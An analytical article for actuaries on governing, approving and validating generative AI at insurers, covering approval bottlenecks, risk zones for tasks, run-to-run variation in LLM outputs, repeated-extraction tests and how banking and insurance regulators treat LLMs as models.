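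These steps suit a valuation system, the software that calculates an insurer's reserves. It has one owner and one purpose, and the owner knows what data will go into it. Staff change it only a few times a year, so a committee that approves it in January can be fairly confident that it will do the same job in December. Its risk is also easy to rank. A mistake could misstate a liability by millions, so the system belongs in the top tier and needs a full independent test. A spreadsheet that tracks study leave is low-risk and might need only an owner and a back-up.

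Each user of a chat assistant is also one of its owners, and each new request may be a new use. If 200 actuaries each send it five requests a day, that makes 220,000 requests in a year of 220 working days, too many for anyone to list and approve. If the insurer instead lists the assistant once, a single risk rating has to cover both a birthday message and code that calculates a reserve. The code would go unchecked if the rating were low, and the birthday message would need full validation if it were high.

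The practical choice is to approve types of use, such as "drafting code for reserve models", but even this can overwhelm a committee. Suppose staff propose 30 uses a month and the committee can review 20. After a year, 120 proposals are waiting and a new one will wait six months. Ranking proposals by risk doesn't help if they all join the same queue. If the low-risk third could bypass it, the queue would stop growing.

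Speakers at the SOA's Toronto seminar called the legal, ethical and compliance checks on a new AI tool the "Approval Gauntlet", according to the January bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. A team that has spent months building a tool will probably put up with these checks, but an actuary with a two-minute question may skip them and open a public chatbot.

### Unapproved use and leaked data

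*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* reports that a low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval at FinCo, its name for a global financial services firm. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, who interviewed 17 FinCo leaders in 2025, wrote the paper for MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, a different group from FutureTech.

FinCo's staff started using unapproved AI tools soon after late 2022 to draft client messages and summarise reports. This alarmed executives, who set up review committees that met monthly for low- and medium-risk proposals and quarterly for high-risk ones. The firm also built a secure internal assistant that masked personal information and logged conversations, but staff needed approval from the legal team and a committee to use it. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which spread more widely than before.

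This is good evidence that an approval process can increase the unapproved use it is meant to prevent, though it comes from one firm and from its leaders' accounts. AI tools were also spreading almost everywhere at the time, so unapproved use at FinCo might have grown even without the committees.

Nobody seems to have published a count of unapproved AI use among actuaries. The SOA Research Institute's 2025 survey comes closest. It asked users what was holding back AI at their organisations, and they wrote in roughly 80 answers. About 15 concerned confidentiality or data security, including fears that company data would reach outside AI models. Others mentioned blanket bans. The answers describe worries and employers' restrictions, but no actual leaks. Actuaries who break a ban also have good reason not to tell a professional body.

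The SOA could use randomised response to get a better estimate of how many respondents use unapproved tools. Each respondent privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. If 65% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of respondents use unapproved tools. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether a particular person broke the rules. The estimate would be less precise, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points for 518 respondents, compared with four for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

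Leaks are harder to count. Someone who pastes a claims file into an outside chatbot may not realise that the vendor can keep it, and the employer may never find out.

### Making the approved route easier

In the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), Dillon warned that convenience is the fastest way to cause a leak. Actuaries hold medical information, claim details and their employers' strategic assumptions, and pasting them into a tool saves time. He didn't think asking staff to be careful was enough, and wanted employers to provide an approved option that is easier to use than the unsafe one. FinCo built a safe assistant but then made it harder to reach than a public chatbot.

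Dillon also listed what a workable governance approach usually includes:

- approved uses and prohibited uses, especially for confidential data
- human involvement in high-stakes outputs, such as reserve analyses
- documentation standards that cover what to check, who checks it and how to record it
- stop rules, which set out when to add review, undo a change or restrict a tool
- norms for disclosing, inside and outside the company, when staff used AI and how they validated the output

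This is a sensible list, but an insurer would have to add a lot to it before staff could follow it. For example, many uses will be neither approved nor prohibited. If staff have to wait for approval in those cases, the insurer may end up with a queue like FinCo's. If they can go ahead, the insurer is relying on whoever wrote the prohibitions to have thought of every dangerous use.

A stop rule also needs numerical thresholds. Suppose an insurer checks 20 of a tool's outputs each month and suspends the tool if two or more contain a serious error. A tool that makes serious errors 2% of the time would fail this test in about 6% of months. A tool that makes them 15% of the time would fail in about 82% of months, so it would still pass nearly one month in five. This rule may be acceptable for internal emails, but it is much too lenient for reserve code.

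### Sorting tasks into zones

In the same Society of Actuaries Research Institute bulletin, Shane Leib, who teaches at the University of Notre Dame and runs an actuarial consultancy, proposed a way to handle the unlisted uses. He argued that actuaries should choose carefully where to use AI, because it can slow expert work down once the time spent checking its output is included. He divided tasks into three zones. In the "Autopilot" zone, actuaries can use AI freely for low-risk, structured work. In the "Co-pilot" zone, AI helps with work such as prototyping a calculation, and a person closely reviews the result. In the "Navigator" zone, actuaries use AI only to check their own reasoning.

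Leib suggested that teams ask where validation is easy, where an error would do little damage, and where professional judgment is indispensable. He put summarising meeting notes in the first category and setting assumptions in the last. The table applies his questions to those two tasks and to two others that he did not classify.

| Task | Is checking easy? | Is the damage from an error small? | Is judgment needed? | Zone |
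|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Yes, for someone who was there | Usually | A little | Free use |
| Data-cleaning script | Partly | No, if the data feeds a reserve | Some | Close review |
| Reserve memorandum | The figures are, the reasoning isn't | No | Yes | Close review for the draft, cross-check only for the conclusions |
| Mortality assumption | No | No | Yes | Cross-check only |

The risk of the data-cleaning script is the easiest of the four to underestimate. Suppose an actuary asks an LLM for a script to remove duplicate records from the file of 1,000 one-year policies. The script treats two records with the same name and date of birth as duplicates, so it deletes the second policy of 50 customers who bought two. The reserve falls from $192,308 to $182,692, which looks reasonable. Leib called this a silent error, because the script runs without failing. A reviewer who compares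 the number of records before and after would see that 50 were missing but would still have to check whether they were duplicates.

Writing a reserve memorandum involves several tasks. An LLM can safely format the tables, and a reviewer can compare each figure with the model's output. The explanation of why the reserve rose is harder to check, because a plausible explanation may be wrong. The actuary is responsible for deciding whether the reserve is adequate. If an insurer puts the whole memorandum in one zone, its rules will be too strict for the tables or too lax for the conclusion about adequacy.

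Even a year of actual deaths is a weak check on the mortality assumption. Three or more of the 1,000 policyholders will die in about 32% of years if the true death rate is 0.2%, and in about 58% of years if it is 0.3%. An actuary who sees three deaths therefore can't tell which rate is right. The actuary could still use an LLM to look for arguments against their choice or for a study they missed.

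### Where sorting by task fails

Leib's three questions leave out confidentiality. Meeting notes are easy to check and an error in them is usually harmless, but the meeting may have been about a takeover or a customer's illness. An actuary who puts the recording into an outside tool has leaked it. Insurers therefore need to decide which data may go into each tool and, separately, what staff may do with the output. They can make the first decision once for each tool, which is much less work than making it for each task.

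Someone may also use an output for something riskier than its original purpose. Suppose an actuary asks an LLM to summarise a long report on why customers cancel their policies. The summary is only background for a meeting, so the risk is low. A month later, a colleague finds it and uses it to set the cancellation assumption. In a talk to students, *Becoming an Actuary in an AI World* (2026), John Buchanan said AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack but bad at finding all of them, because current models tend to stop too soon. If the summary omits a group of customers, the colleague can't tell without opening the report.

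One highly regulated organisation that van der Meulen and colleagues studied partly addresses this by sorting projects by risk. High-risk projects go to a committee, medium-risk ones use platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk teams proceed on their own with approved tools. The organisation periodically reviews whether each project's risk has changed. These reviews would catch a small tool that had gradually become important, but probably not the summary, which was used in an assumption within a month. A simpler rule for summaries is that anyone who bases a decision on one has to check the source.

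People who sort their own tasks also have an incentive to choose the zone with the least review. An actuary in a hurry might describe a reserve calculation as "data preparation". An intake form would leave less room for this if it asked factual questions instead of whether a task is low-risk. For example, it could ask whether the output will affect a figure in the accounts and whether the input contains customer data.

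Agents make sorting harder still, because they combine many tasks in one request. The agent in Spong's experience study did the whole job, including some steps that would belong in Leib's second zone and some arguably in his third. The whole chain needs at least as much care as its riskiest step, and errors accumulate across steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only about 82% of the time. Spong raised auditability and data governance as obstacles in the essay, according to the July bulletin of the SOA Research Institute.

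### Supervising AI like a new employee

One response to agents is to decide in advance how a person will supervise the steps. *Control, Collaboration, Augmentation* (2026), an article by Dave Ingram and Yukki Yeung in *The Actuary*, describes three ways to do this. Under control, the actuary spells out the steps and checks each result before the AI starts the next step, as a supervisor would with a trainee. Under collaboration, the AI does the steps it is good at and the actuary keeps those that need judgment. Under augmentation, the actuary does the work and the AI suggests an outline, looks for gaps or argues against the conclusions.

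Control suits the ten-step agent best, because the actuary can catch a mistake in the second step before eight more depend on it. It also gives up much of the speed that made the agent attractive. Ingram had earlier recommended a similar approach for code: splitting a project into small pieces, having the AI write each one separately and then joining them. This keeps the actuary in charge of the design, but the actuary still has to test the joined program, because two correct pieces can be incompatible. For example, one may produce monthly death rates while the next expects annual ones.

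Ingram and Yeung thought AI probably needs more supervision than a trainee, partly because it may not remember today's corrections tomorrow. That is a problem for the Toronto presenters' proposal to govern generative AI like a new employee, who starts with small tasks and gets more responsibility after doing them well. An AI system can also build up a good record, but its vendor may then replace the underlying model. The insurer would have to start the probation again with each new version, because the record would cover only the old model.

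*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether calling AI an employee also changes how carefully people check its work. Managers in finance and human resources each reviewed five documents that contained deliberate errors. The researchers told each manager that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. On average, the label made no statistically significant difference to how carefully managers checked the documents.

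The label did make a difference among the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. These managers caught about 44% of the errors with the "AI tool" label and about 37% with the "AI employee" label. With the "AI employee" label, they also asked for further review about 72% of the time instead of 50%, and assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI.

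This subgroup contained about 290 of the 1,261 managers surveyed, so the estimates are fairly rough. AI agents were more common on the charts of large companies and companies that encouraged AI, so something other than the chart may explain the result. The extra reviews could also make up for most of the missed errors. If second reviewers caught the same share of the remaining errors as the first, reviewers would catch about 56% of errors in total with the tool label and 54% with the employee label, but the company would pay for many more reviews to reach 54%.

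The experiment tested a label, but the Toronto presenters proposed closer supervision, which an insurer can adopt without the label. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. An insurer could name that person in its model inventory, which already has a place for the owner's name.

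## Why the same request can produce different answers

The person responsible for an AI tool's work may check an answer by sending the same request again. If a spreadsheet or a seeded simulation gave a different result, someone would have changed something. An LLM can give a different result just because the software drew a different random number or the load on the vendor's computers changed. A reworded request, a different attachment or a new version of the model could also change the answer, and an actuary has to know the cause before deciding what to fix.

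### Scores, probabilities and temperature

To choose each token, an LLM first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which depends on the request and on the text so far. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest-scoring token. The software draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

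The earlier request for a reserve program did not specify when the insurer pays its claims. The choice might come down to a single token, with a score of 2 for the end of the year and 1 for the middle. At T = 1, the end-of-year token would have a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, so about 27% of the programs would assume mid-year payment and return the higher reserve. At T = 0.5, the formula doubles the gap between the scores, and the end-of-year token's probability rises to 88%. At T = 0.1, the mid-year token would appear only about once in 22,000 draws.

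A long answer contains many such choices, though most are between harmless synonyms. At T = 1, two runs choosing between tokens with probabilities of 73% and 27% make the same choice about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). They match on all ten of ten such choices less than 1% of the time, compared with about 9% at T = 0.5.

Users can't always set the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which LLMs took a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the setting. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) found that GPT-5.2 accepts it only when its built-in reasoning is switched off.

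A setting can also fail without producing an error message. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a test of AI agents, Gemini 3 Pro took identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers then changed a second setting, which excludes unlikely tokens, and the sequences began to vary. The first result alone would have made the model look far more stable than it was.

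### Why temperature zero is not enough

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score. With no random draw, the same request should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't because computers round numbers.

Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant figures. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. An LLM computes its scores from very long sums, and many LLMs use a number format, BF16, that keeps fewer than three significant figures.

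The error matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered the same question twice. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that word on, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Rounding can change an answer only when the computer adds the numbers in a different order. Vendors process many customers' requests together in a batch to save money, and the size of the batch can affect how the processor splits up the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on 2025 work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order often stays the same as long as the batch size does. An actuary's request might share a batch with seven others in the morning and 31 at noon. Saving a seed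 would not prevent the resulting differences, because a seed fixes only the random draw.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that running a request alone twice never changed a token, but running it in a batch of 32 changed some. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five open models. They stopped counting at the first difference in each answer because after that the model is continuing a different text.

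Changing a small share of tokens can change a large share of answers. The small model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested on school maths problems changed about 0.65% of its tokens. If those changes were random, an average answer of 119 tokens would have a 54% chance of containing at least one. In the test, 53.8% of the 256 answers differed.

Yuan and colleagues found differences in over 90% of one model's answers to 500 maths problems, but they varied the type and number of processors as well as the batch size. The model's accuracy was much steadier than its wording, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point across set-ups. On a harder test the standard deviation was about nine points, though that test had only 30 problems, so each one counted for more than three points. Accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change, because one answer may become wrong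 as another becomes right.

All these rates come from fairly small open models. Researchers can control the batch when they run a model themselves, but not when they send requests to a commercial vendor. The rates for the models that insurers use could be higher or lower.

A quick test could easily miss these differences. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a trial of one request under five batch conditions. Only the batch of eight gave a different answer from the request run alone, and the difference began at the 58th token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps when the text was 384 tokens long, but at none when it was 512. A test of only the longer text would have made the model seem perfectly repeatable.

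Engineers can restore exact repeatability, but this takes more computing resources. Yuan and colleagues cut the share of differing answers from over 90% to 2.2% by using a more precise number format, which doubled the memory and time required. Chu and colleagues made two models fully repeatable by recalculating only the near ties, which were 15% to 19% of steps. Training a model to avoid near ties worked less well. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, 38.1% of answers still differed, and accuracy fell by almost three percentage points.

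*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a solvable engineering problem, and the evidence supports that. An insurer that runs an open model on its own computers could now adopt methods that make the model's output exactly repeatable, but one that rents a model depends on the vendor to offer them.

### From different words to different figures

Whether variation matters depends partly on how much the request leaves open. Cui and Alexander asked six models to analyse public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. Each model had to combine 12 annual files, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate reappointment rates and test whether those rates were related to the number of appointments. The researchers ran the task 480 times, ten for each combination of model, temperature and way of presenting it.

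The estimates differed between runs even at temperature zero. They fell into clusters, which suggests that the models were analyzing the data in a few distinct ways. Some runs left out files or read the years differently. Others differed in how they treated missing values or ordered tied records. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few would have supported the opposite conclusion.

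This is the claims-timing problem again, with more assumptions unspecified. Human analysts also face it. Cui and Alexander cite an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data on football referees. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

When a request specifies nearly everything, the answers can differ in wording but give the same figures. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) used a team of AI agents to translate two reserving programs into another programming language, ten times each. The translations differed in variable names, comments and structure. But the simpler program's total reserve was the same every time, because the original code already contained every assumption.

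Some of that agreement came from the set-up, because the agents had to match the original program's figures in a series of tests and try again if they failed. But eight of the ten translations of the simpler program passed without a retry.

### Rewording, context and new versions

Two people who think they sent the same request may have worded it differently, attached different documents or used different versions of the model, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove these differences. In the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Dave Dillon listed changes in prompts, context and model versions as causes of inconsistent results.

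*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured the first two causes separately from exact repetition. The table gives the number of different answers divided by the number of runs. In the third row, each request included the previous answer.

| Request | GPT-4o mini, T = 0 | Llama 3.1 8B, T = 0 | GPT-4o mini, T = 0.7 | Llama 3.1 8B, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
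| Exact repeat | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Slightly reworded | 0.57 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Previous answer included | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A value of 0.24 at temperature zero corresponds to about seven different answers in 30 runs. Rewording the request more than doubled the figure for GPT-4o mini and tripled it for Llama. The measure counts answers as different if their wording differs at all, so it is weak evidence of how often the meaning changed.

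The Llama result for exact repeats is a little surprising, because Nicholson ran that model one request at a time with a fixed seed, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changes when they ran requests alone. Something else in the set-up may have varied.

Including the previous answer in the prompt made GPT-4o mini's answers more alike. The average overlap in their words rose from 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means the same set of words. An actuary who asks GPT-4o mini again in the same chat may therefore get a near copy of the first answer instead of a second opinion. Llama's answers became less alike, with the overlap falling from 0.97 to 0.91.

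To measure the effect of rewording a request, a researcher has to repeat each version, because otherwise an apparent effect of the wording could be ordinary run-to-run variation. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses this design for questions about bird flu. The researchers sent each model 15 questions and five variants of each question, repeating every version 30 times, for 5,400 responses in total.

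Jeff Heaton, who works on AI at the reinsurer RGA, gave an insurance example in the March bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. He asked an LLM twice for a one-sentence summary of the life insurance concerns in a synthetic medical record. Both summaries described a 50-year-old man with uncontrolled high blood pressure and early diabetes. Only the first mentioned that he didn't smoke, and only the second mentioned his abnormal blood fats, inactivity and family history.

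Heaton then asked an LLM to rate how similar the two summaries were, and it gave them 7 out of 10. When he wrote a more precise request for a list of concerns, each with a medical category and a severity score, the answers consistently scored 9 or 10 for similarity. He blamed the vague prompt for the earlier difference. This is plausible because a single sentence can't include every concern, so the LLM had to choose which to include.

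This demonstrates the effect but doesn't measure it, since Heaton reported no sample size and relied on an LLM to judge similarity. The precise request asks only for documented conditions and risk factors, so an LLM that follows it will always leave out that the man doesn't smoke, which an underwriter would want to know. When a precise request causes the same omission in every answer, comparing the answers will not reveal it.

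A vendor's update is harder to notice because the actuary's request hasn't changed. Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn that a vendor can alter a model without telling its users. They recommend recording the model's full version name with every output and requesting that version by name, which is possible until the vendor retires it.

An update can change results more abruptly at temperature zero. Suppose the end-of-year token has a score of 2.0 and the mid-year token 1.9, and an update swaps the two scores. At T = 1, the share of programs that assume mid-year payment rises from 48% to 52%, which few people would notice. At T = 0, it rises from 0% to 100%.

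### The 900 extractions

Hatzesberger, an actuary at Deloitte, and Nonneman, a data scientist at the insurer Achmea, also ran the repetition test most relevant to actuaries. They asked five LLMs to find three types of data in the 2025 annual reports of the insurers AXA, Generali and Zurich. The first was the solvency ratio, which compares an insurer's capital with what its regulator requires. The others were the discount rates an insurer uses to value future payments and its financial strength ratings, which are rating agencies' opinions of its ability to pay claims. They repeated each combination of model, insurer and data type 20 times at temperature zero, for a total of 900 extractions.

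The software split each report into overlapping passages and picked up to ten that best matched the request. It gave the same passages to every LLM, which had to reply in a fixed format, such as a whole number and one of two regulatory labels for the solvency ratio. Hatzesberger and Nonneman had looked up the right answers by hand and gave no partial credit, so one wrong rate among Generali's 18 would have made the whole extraction count as wrong.

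All five models scored 100% on solvency ratios and discount rates. The ratings were harder, and the scores in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute differ from those in the paper's revised version.

| Model | Ratings score in the bulletin | Ratings score in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91.7% | 71.7% |
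| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Each score covers 60 runs, so GPT-5.4 mini passed 55 times in one account and 43 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The prompt, the scoring or the model may have changed between the two sets of runs. An actuary who read only the bulletin would put the model's failure rate at about 8% instead of 28%.

The fixed format probably helped produce the perfect scores, because it left the LLMs little room to vary their answers. Hatzesberger and Nonneman's earlier version of the experiment also asked for each insurer's approach to cyber risk in free text. The figures were identical from run to run. The wording of the cyber-risk answers varied slightly, but the main points stayed the same.

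GPT-4.1 mini's score of 66.7% means it passed 40 times out of 60. It could have failed a third of the time on every insurer, or passed every time on two insurers and failed every time on the third. In the first case, an actuary who repeated the request would soon see different answers. In the second, an actuary asking about the third insurer could get the same wrong rating 20 times and take the agreement as confirmation.

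The averages don't show which of these happened, but AXA's report is a likely source of errors. It lists the holding company's ratings separately from those of its main insurance subsidiaries, and the smaller models sometimes picked the wrong ones. These models had received the right passages, so the errors came from how they read them.

When Cui and Alexander gave Gemini Flash 3 its task in separate steps, it failed at the second step in every run, at every temperature, because its code looked for files in the wrong place. The program crashed, so the failure was obvious. A credit rating for the wrong AXA company is harder to notice because it looks like any other rating.

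### How much 20 correct answers prove

Even a perfect score leaves room for error. If a model gets one report wrong at a rate of e, and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − e)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

After 20 correct runs and no failures, an actuary can be 95% confident only that the error rate is no higher than 13.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 correct runs with no failures. Runs sent one after another may also be processed in similar batches, in which case they are not fully independent and the true limit is higher.

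This limit applies only to the same question about the same report. The 20 runs on AXA's report all depend on how AXA laid out its ratings, so they are almost no evidence about an insurer with a different layout. For that reason, the three insurers' runs can't be pooled into 60 successes, which would lower the limit to 4.9%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty allowed for a similar problem by calculating their margins of error from whole questions or sequences instead of single tokens, since tokens in the same answer are related.

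If every run on a report gave the same result, the 60 runs would amount to only three observations. Three successes out of three would be consistent with a model that fails on up to 63% of insurers' reports (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). The 60 runs are probably equivalent to somewhere between three and 60 independent runs. Statisticians estimate this number as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per report and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same report. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 runs are equivalent to about six independent runs.

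Running each model once on 60 different insurers' reports would have taken about the same amount of computing. If the insurers were chosen at random and a model got every report right, its error rate on other insurers' reports would be at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence. This would have taken more human work, because someone would have had to read 60 annual reports to find the right answers.

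## Validating a model when the output is generated text or code

Validation means having someone other than the builder test whether a model is sound and fit for its purpose. The tester has to recognise a wrong output, which is often the hardest part when the output is text. An insurer can test an extraction tool by reading 60 annual reports and comparing the tool's output with the correct answers, but a reserve memorandum has no single correct version because two good actuaries would write different ones.

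### The validation cycle

A full validation has roughly six steps. The validator defines the model's purpose, examines its theory, replicates its results and compares them with actual outcomes. After that, someone has to control changes to the model and monitor it in use.

The reserve model for the 1,000 one-year policies calculates how much money the insurer needs on the first day to pay the expected claims. A written specification sets out the inputs, the formula and the timing of payments, and the validator can check the program against it line by line. An LLM has no such specification, so the insurer has to write one for each task, such as using four named tables to draft the part of a memorandum that explains why the reserve changed. The prompt covers only part of this specification, because the validator also needs to know which mistakes would make the draft unacceptable.

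A validator can challenge the reserve model's theory by objecting, for example, that a single death rate is too crude or that claims fall in the middle of the year. But knowing how an LLM picks its next token reveals almost nothing about whether it will describe a new death rate correctly. Vendors also seldom disclose their training data, so the validator can't tell whether the LLM learned about reserving from current standards or from old exam notes. US bank regulators allow for opaque models to some extent. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* suggests that comparing a model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory, though it was not written about generative AI.

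A validator can replicate the reserve by rebuilding the calculation independently and getting $192,308, but an explanation of the reserve may have more than one right version. Suppose the insurer raises its assumed death rate from 0.2% to 0.22% and cuts its interest rate from 4% to 3%. The reserve rises by about $21,300, to $213,592. An actuary who changes the death rate first will attribute $19,231 of the rise to the higher death rate and $2,054 to the lower interest rate. One who changes the interest rate first will get $19,417 and $1,867. Both are correct, so a validator who uses one actuary's memorandum as the standard will wrongly fail the other's.

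### What reserve validation can prove

Checking a reserve against outcomes is slow even without AI. Yulia Nechay and Ben Zickel point out in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute that insurers learn the true cost of claims only years later. Most validation of claims reserves therefore checks whether the assumptions and results look plausible, not whether the predictions were accurate. Two competent actuaries can study the same claims and reach materially different reserves, because they have to choose how to group the data, treat large claims and allow for inflation.

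This makes the older controls look weaker than the study's headline implies. It also suggests that an LLM's draft could pass a plausibility check more easily than any other test, because LLMs are very good at writing plausible text.

Nechay and Zickel recommend using AI as a second opinion. The actuaries keep their usual process, and a separate machine learning model estimates the reserve from the same data. If the two figures are close, the actuaries can be more confident in their estimate, which may need less review. If they are far apart, someone looks for the reason. The proposed model is a statistical model rather than an LLM, and an actuary can interpret its parts, such as inflation and the speed at which claims develop. Nechay and Zickel would validate it by hiding whole blocks of later claims and testing how well it forecasts them.

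The article argues for the idea but reports no results. Both authors are executives at PredicTri, so they may have a commercial interest in it. Agreement between two estimates is also weaker evidence when the estimates are less independent. If each has a standard error of 5% and the errors are independent, the estimates will differ by more than 10 percentage points about 16% of the time, even though neither contains a mistake. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both methods use the same data, a gap that large will appear only about 0.2% of the time. Both estimates could then be 10% too low and still agree closely.

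An LLM is harder to test on past claims than a statistical model. A statistical model that an actuary fits to data up to 2021 contains no information about 2022. An LLM's training data may include insurers' 2022 results, so a good forecast of that year could partly reproduce those results.

### Changes and monitoring

An insurer decides when to change its own reserve model. It can run the old and new versions on the same policies and explain the difference before anyone relies on the new one. When it uses a vendor's LLM, the vendor makes many of the changes. Others are easy to overlook because they don't affect the LLM itself. Karen Bennet, who works on AI standards, said in the March bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute that an AI system also includes its prompts, outside services and operational controls. A validator who approved the model might not know that someone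 later rewrote the prompt. Bennet thought documentation of such changes had to be automatic because people can't keep it up by hand.

To monitor the reserve model, an actuary compares actual deaths with expected ones. Dale Hall's summary of the NIST report, in the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, lists two obstacles to doing the same for AI. Organisations struggle to establish a baseline for normal performance, and they often lack reliable correct answers once a system is in use. Hall also noted that little is known about how users' behaviour changes over time. This makes it harder to interpret one of the most obvious measures, the number of corrections reviewers make to AI drafts. If corrections fall by half, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely.

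### Which rules treat an LLM as a model

The rules on model validation differ on whether an LLM is a model. ASOP 56, the US actuarial standard on modelling, binds individual actuaries. Vajira Manathunga, who directs an actuarial science programme, wrote in the same May bulletin that its main requirements are for actuaries to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to make sure it operates within an appropriate governance framework. The standard dates from 2019, so how it applies to a chat assistant is partly a matter of interpretation. A program that calculates reserves is a model regardless of who or what wrote it. For a memo, the actuary also has to follow ASOP 41, on actuarial communications, which Manathunga said requires clear disclosure of a work product's limitations.

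US bank regulators have excluded LLMs from their main guidance. From 2011, banks followed SR 11-7, whose broad definition of a model covered quantitative methods built on economic, financial, statistical or mathematical theory, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates. The agencies dropped the word "mathematical" and excluded simple arithmetic like that found in spreadsheets. The hand calculation of the $192,308 reserve might therefore not count as a model, though a full valuation system would.

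In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI and AI agents from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", but they still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for these tools. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers, and the agencies won't criticise a bank for not following it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

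The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners that is also non-binding. "Super intelligence" means AI, a name changed to follow an executive order. The OCC (2026) considers the framework more applicable to generative AI and agents than to older models, and used AI to help prepare it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for AI under the framework. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to outputs that vary and to models that vendors keep updating.

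These documents give the MIT study some support from outside the actuarial profession. Regulators who had just rewritten their model guidance chose not to apply it to generative AI, and one of them later suggested adapting its principles. But they said they did this because the technology was new, and did not report that the old tests had failed. None of this guidance binds insurers. SS1/23, the Bank of England's 2023 statement on model risk, is also for banks.

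Canada has taken the opposite approach. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks and life, property and casualty insurers, but OSFI decided not to apply it to pension plans. The earlier version applied only to models that produce quantitative estimates, according to the law firm DWW. The new one covers any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that "processes input data to generate results". An LLM that drafts a memo falls within this definition because the memo is a result.

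During the consultation on OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, companies asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. In the letter published with the guideline, OSFI grants no blanket exemption, but it lets each company assign its own risk ratings and skip the full process for models with negligible risk. OSFI added that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm.

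OSFI was stricter about vendors. It refused companies the grace period they wanted for validating vendors' updates after they had gone live, though a company may set its own policy for limited use before validation is complete. If a vendor won't share enough documentation, the company still has to get it or decide whether the risk is acceptable. OSFI also expects companies to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. An insurer can do that with an open LLM on its own computers, but not with a rented one that the vendor has withdrawn, unless the contract provides for it.

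### When the AI writes the program

Much of the validation problem disappears if the LLM writes a program to do the calculation, because the saved program is reproducible and a validator can read, rebuild and test it like any other. On this view, controls built for deterministic models are still adequate, and insurers only have to apply them to the finished code.

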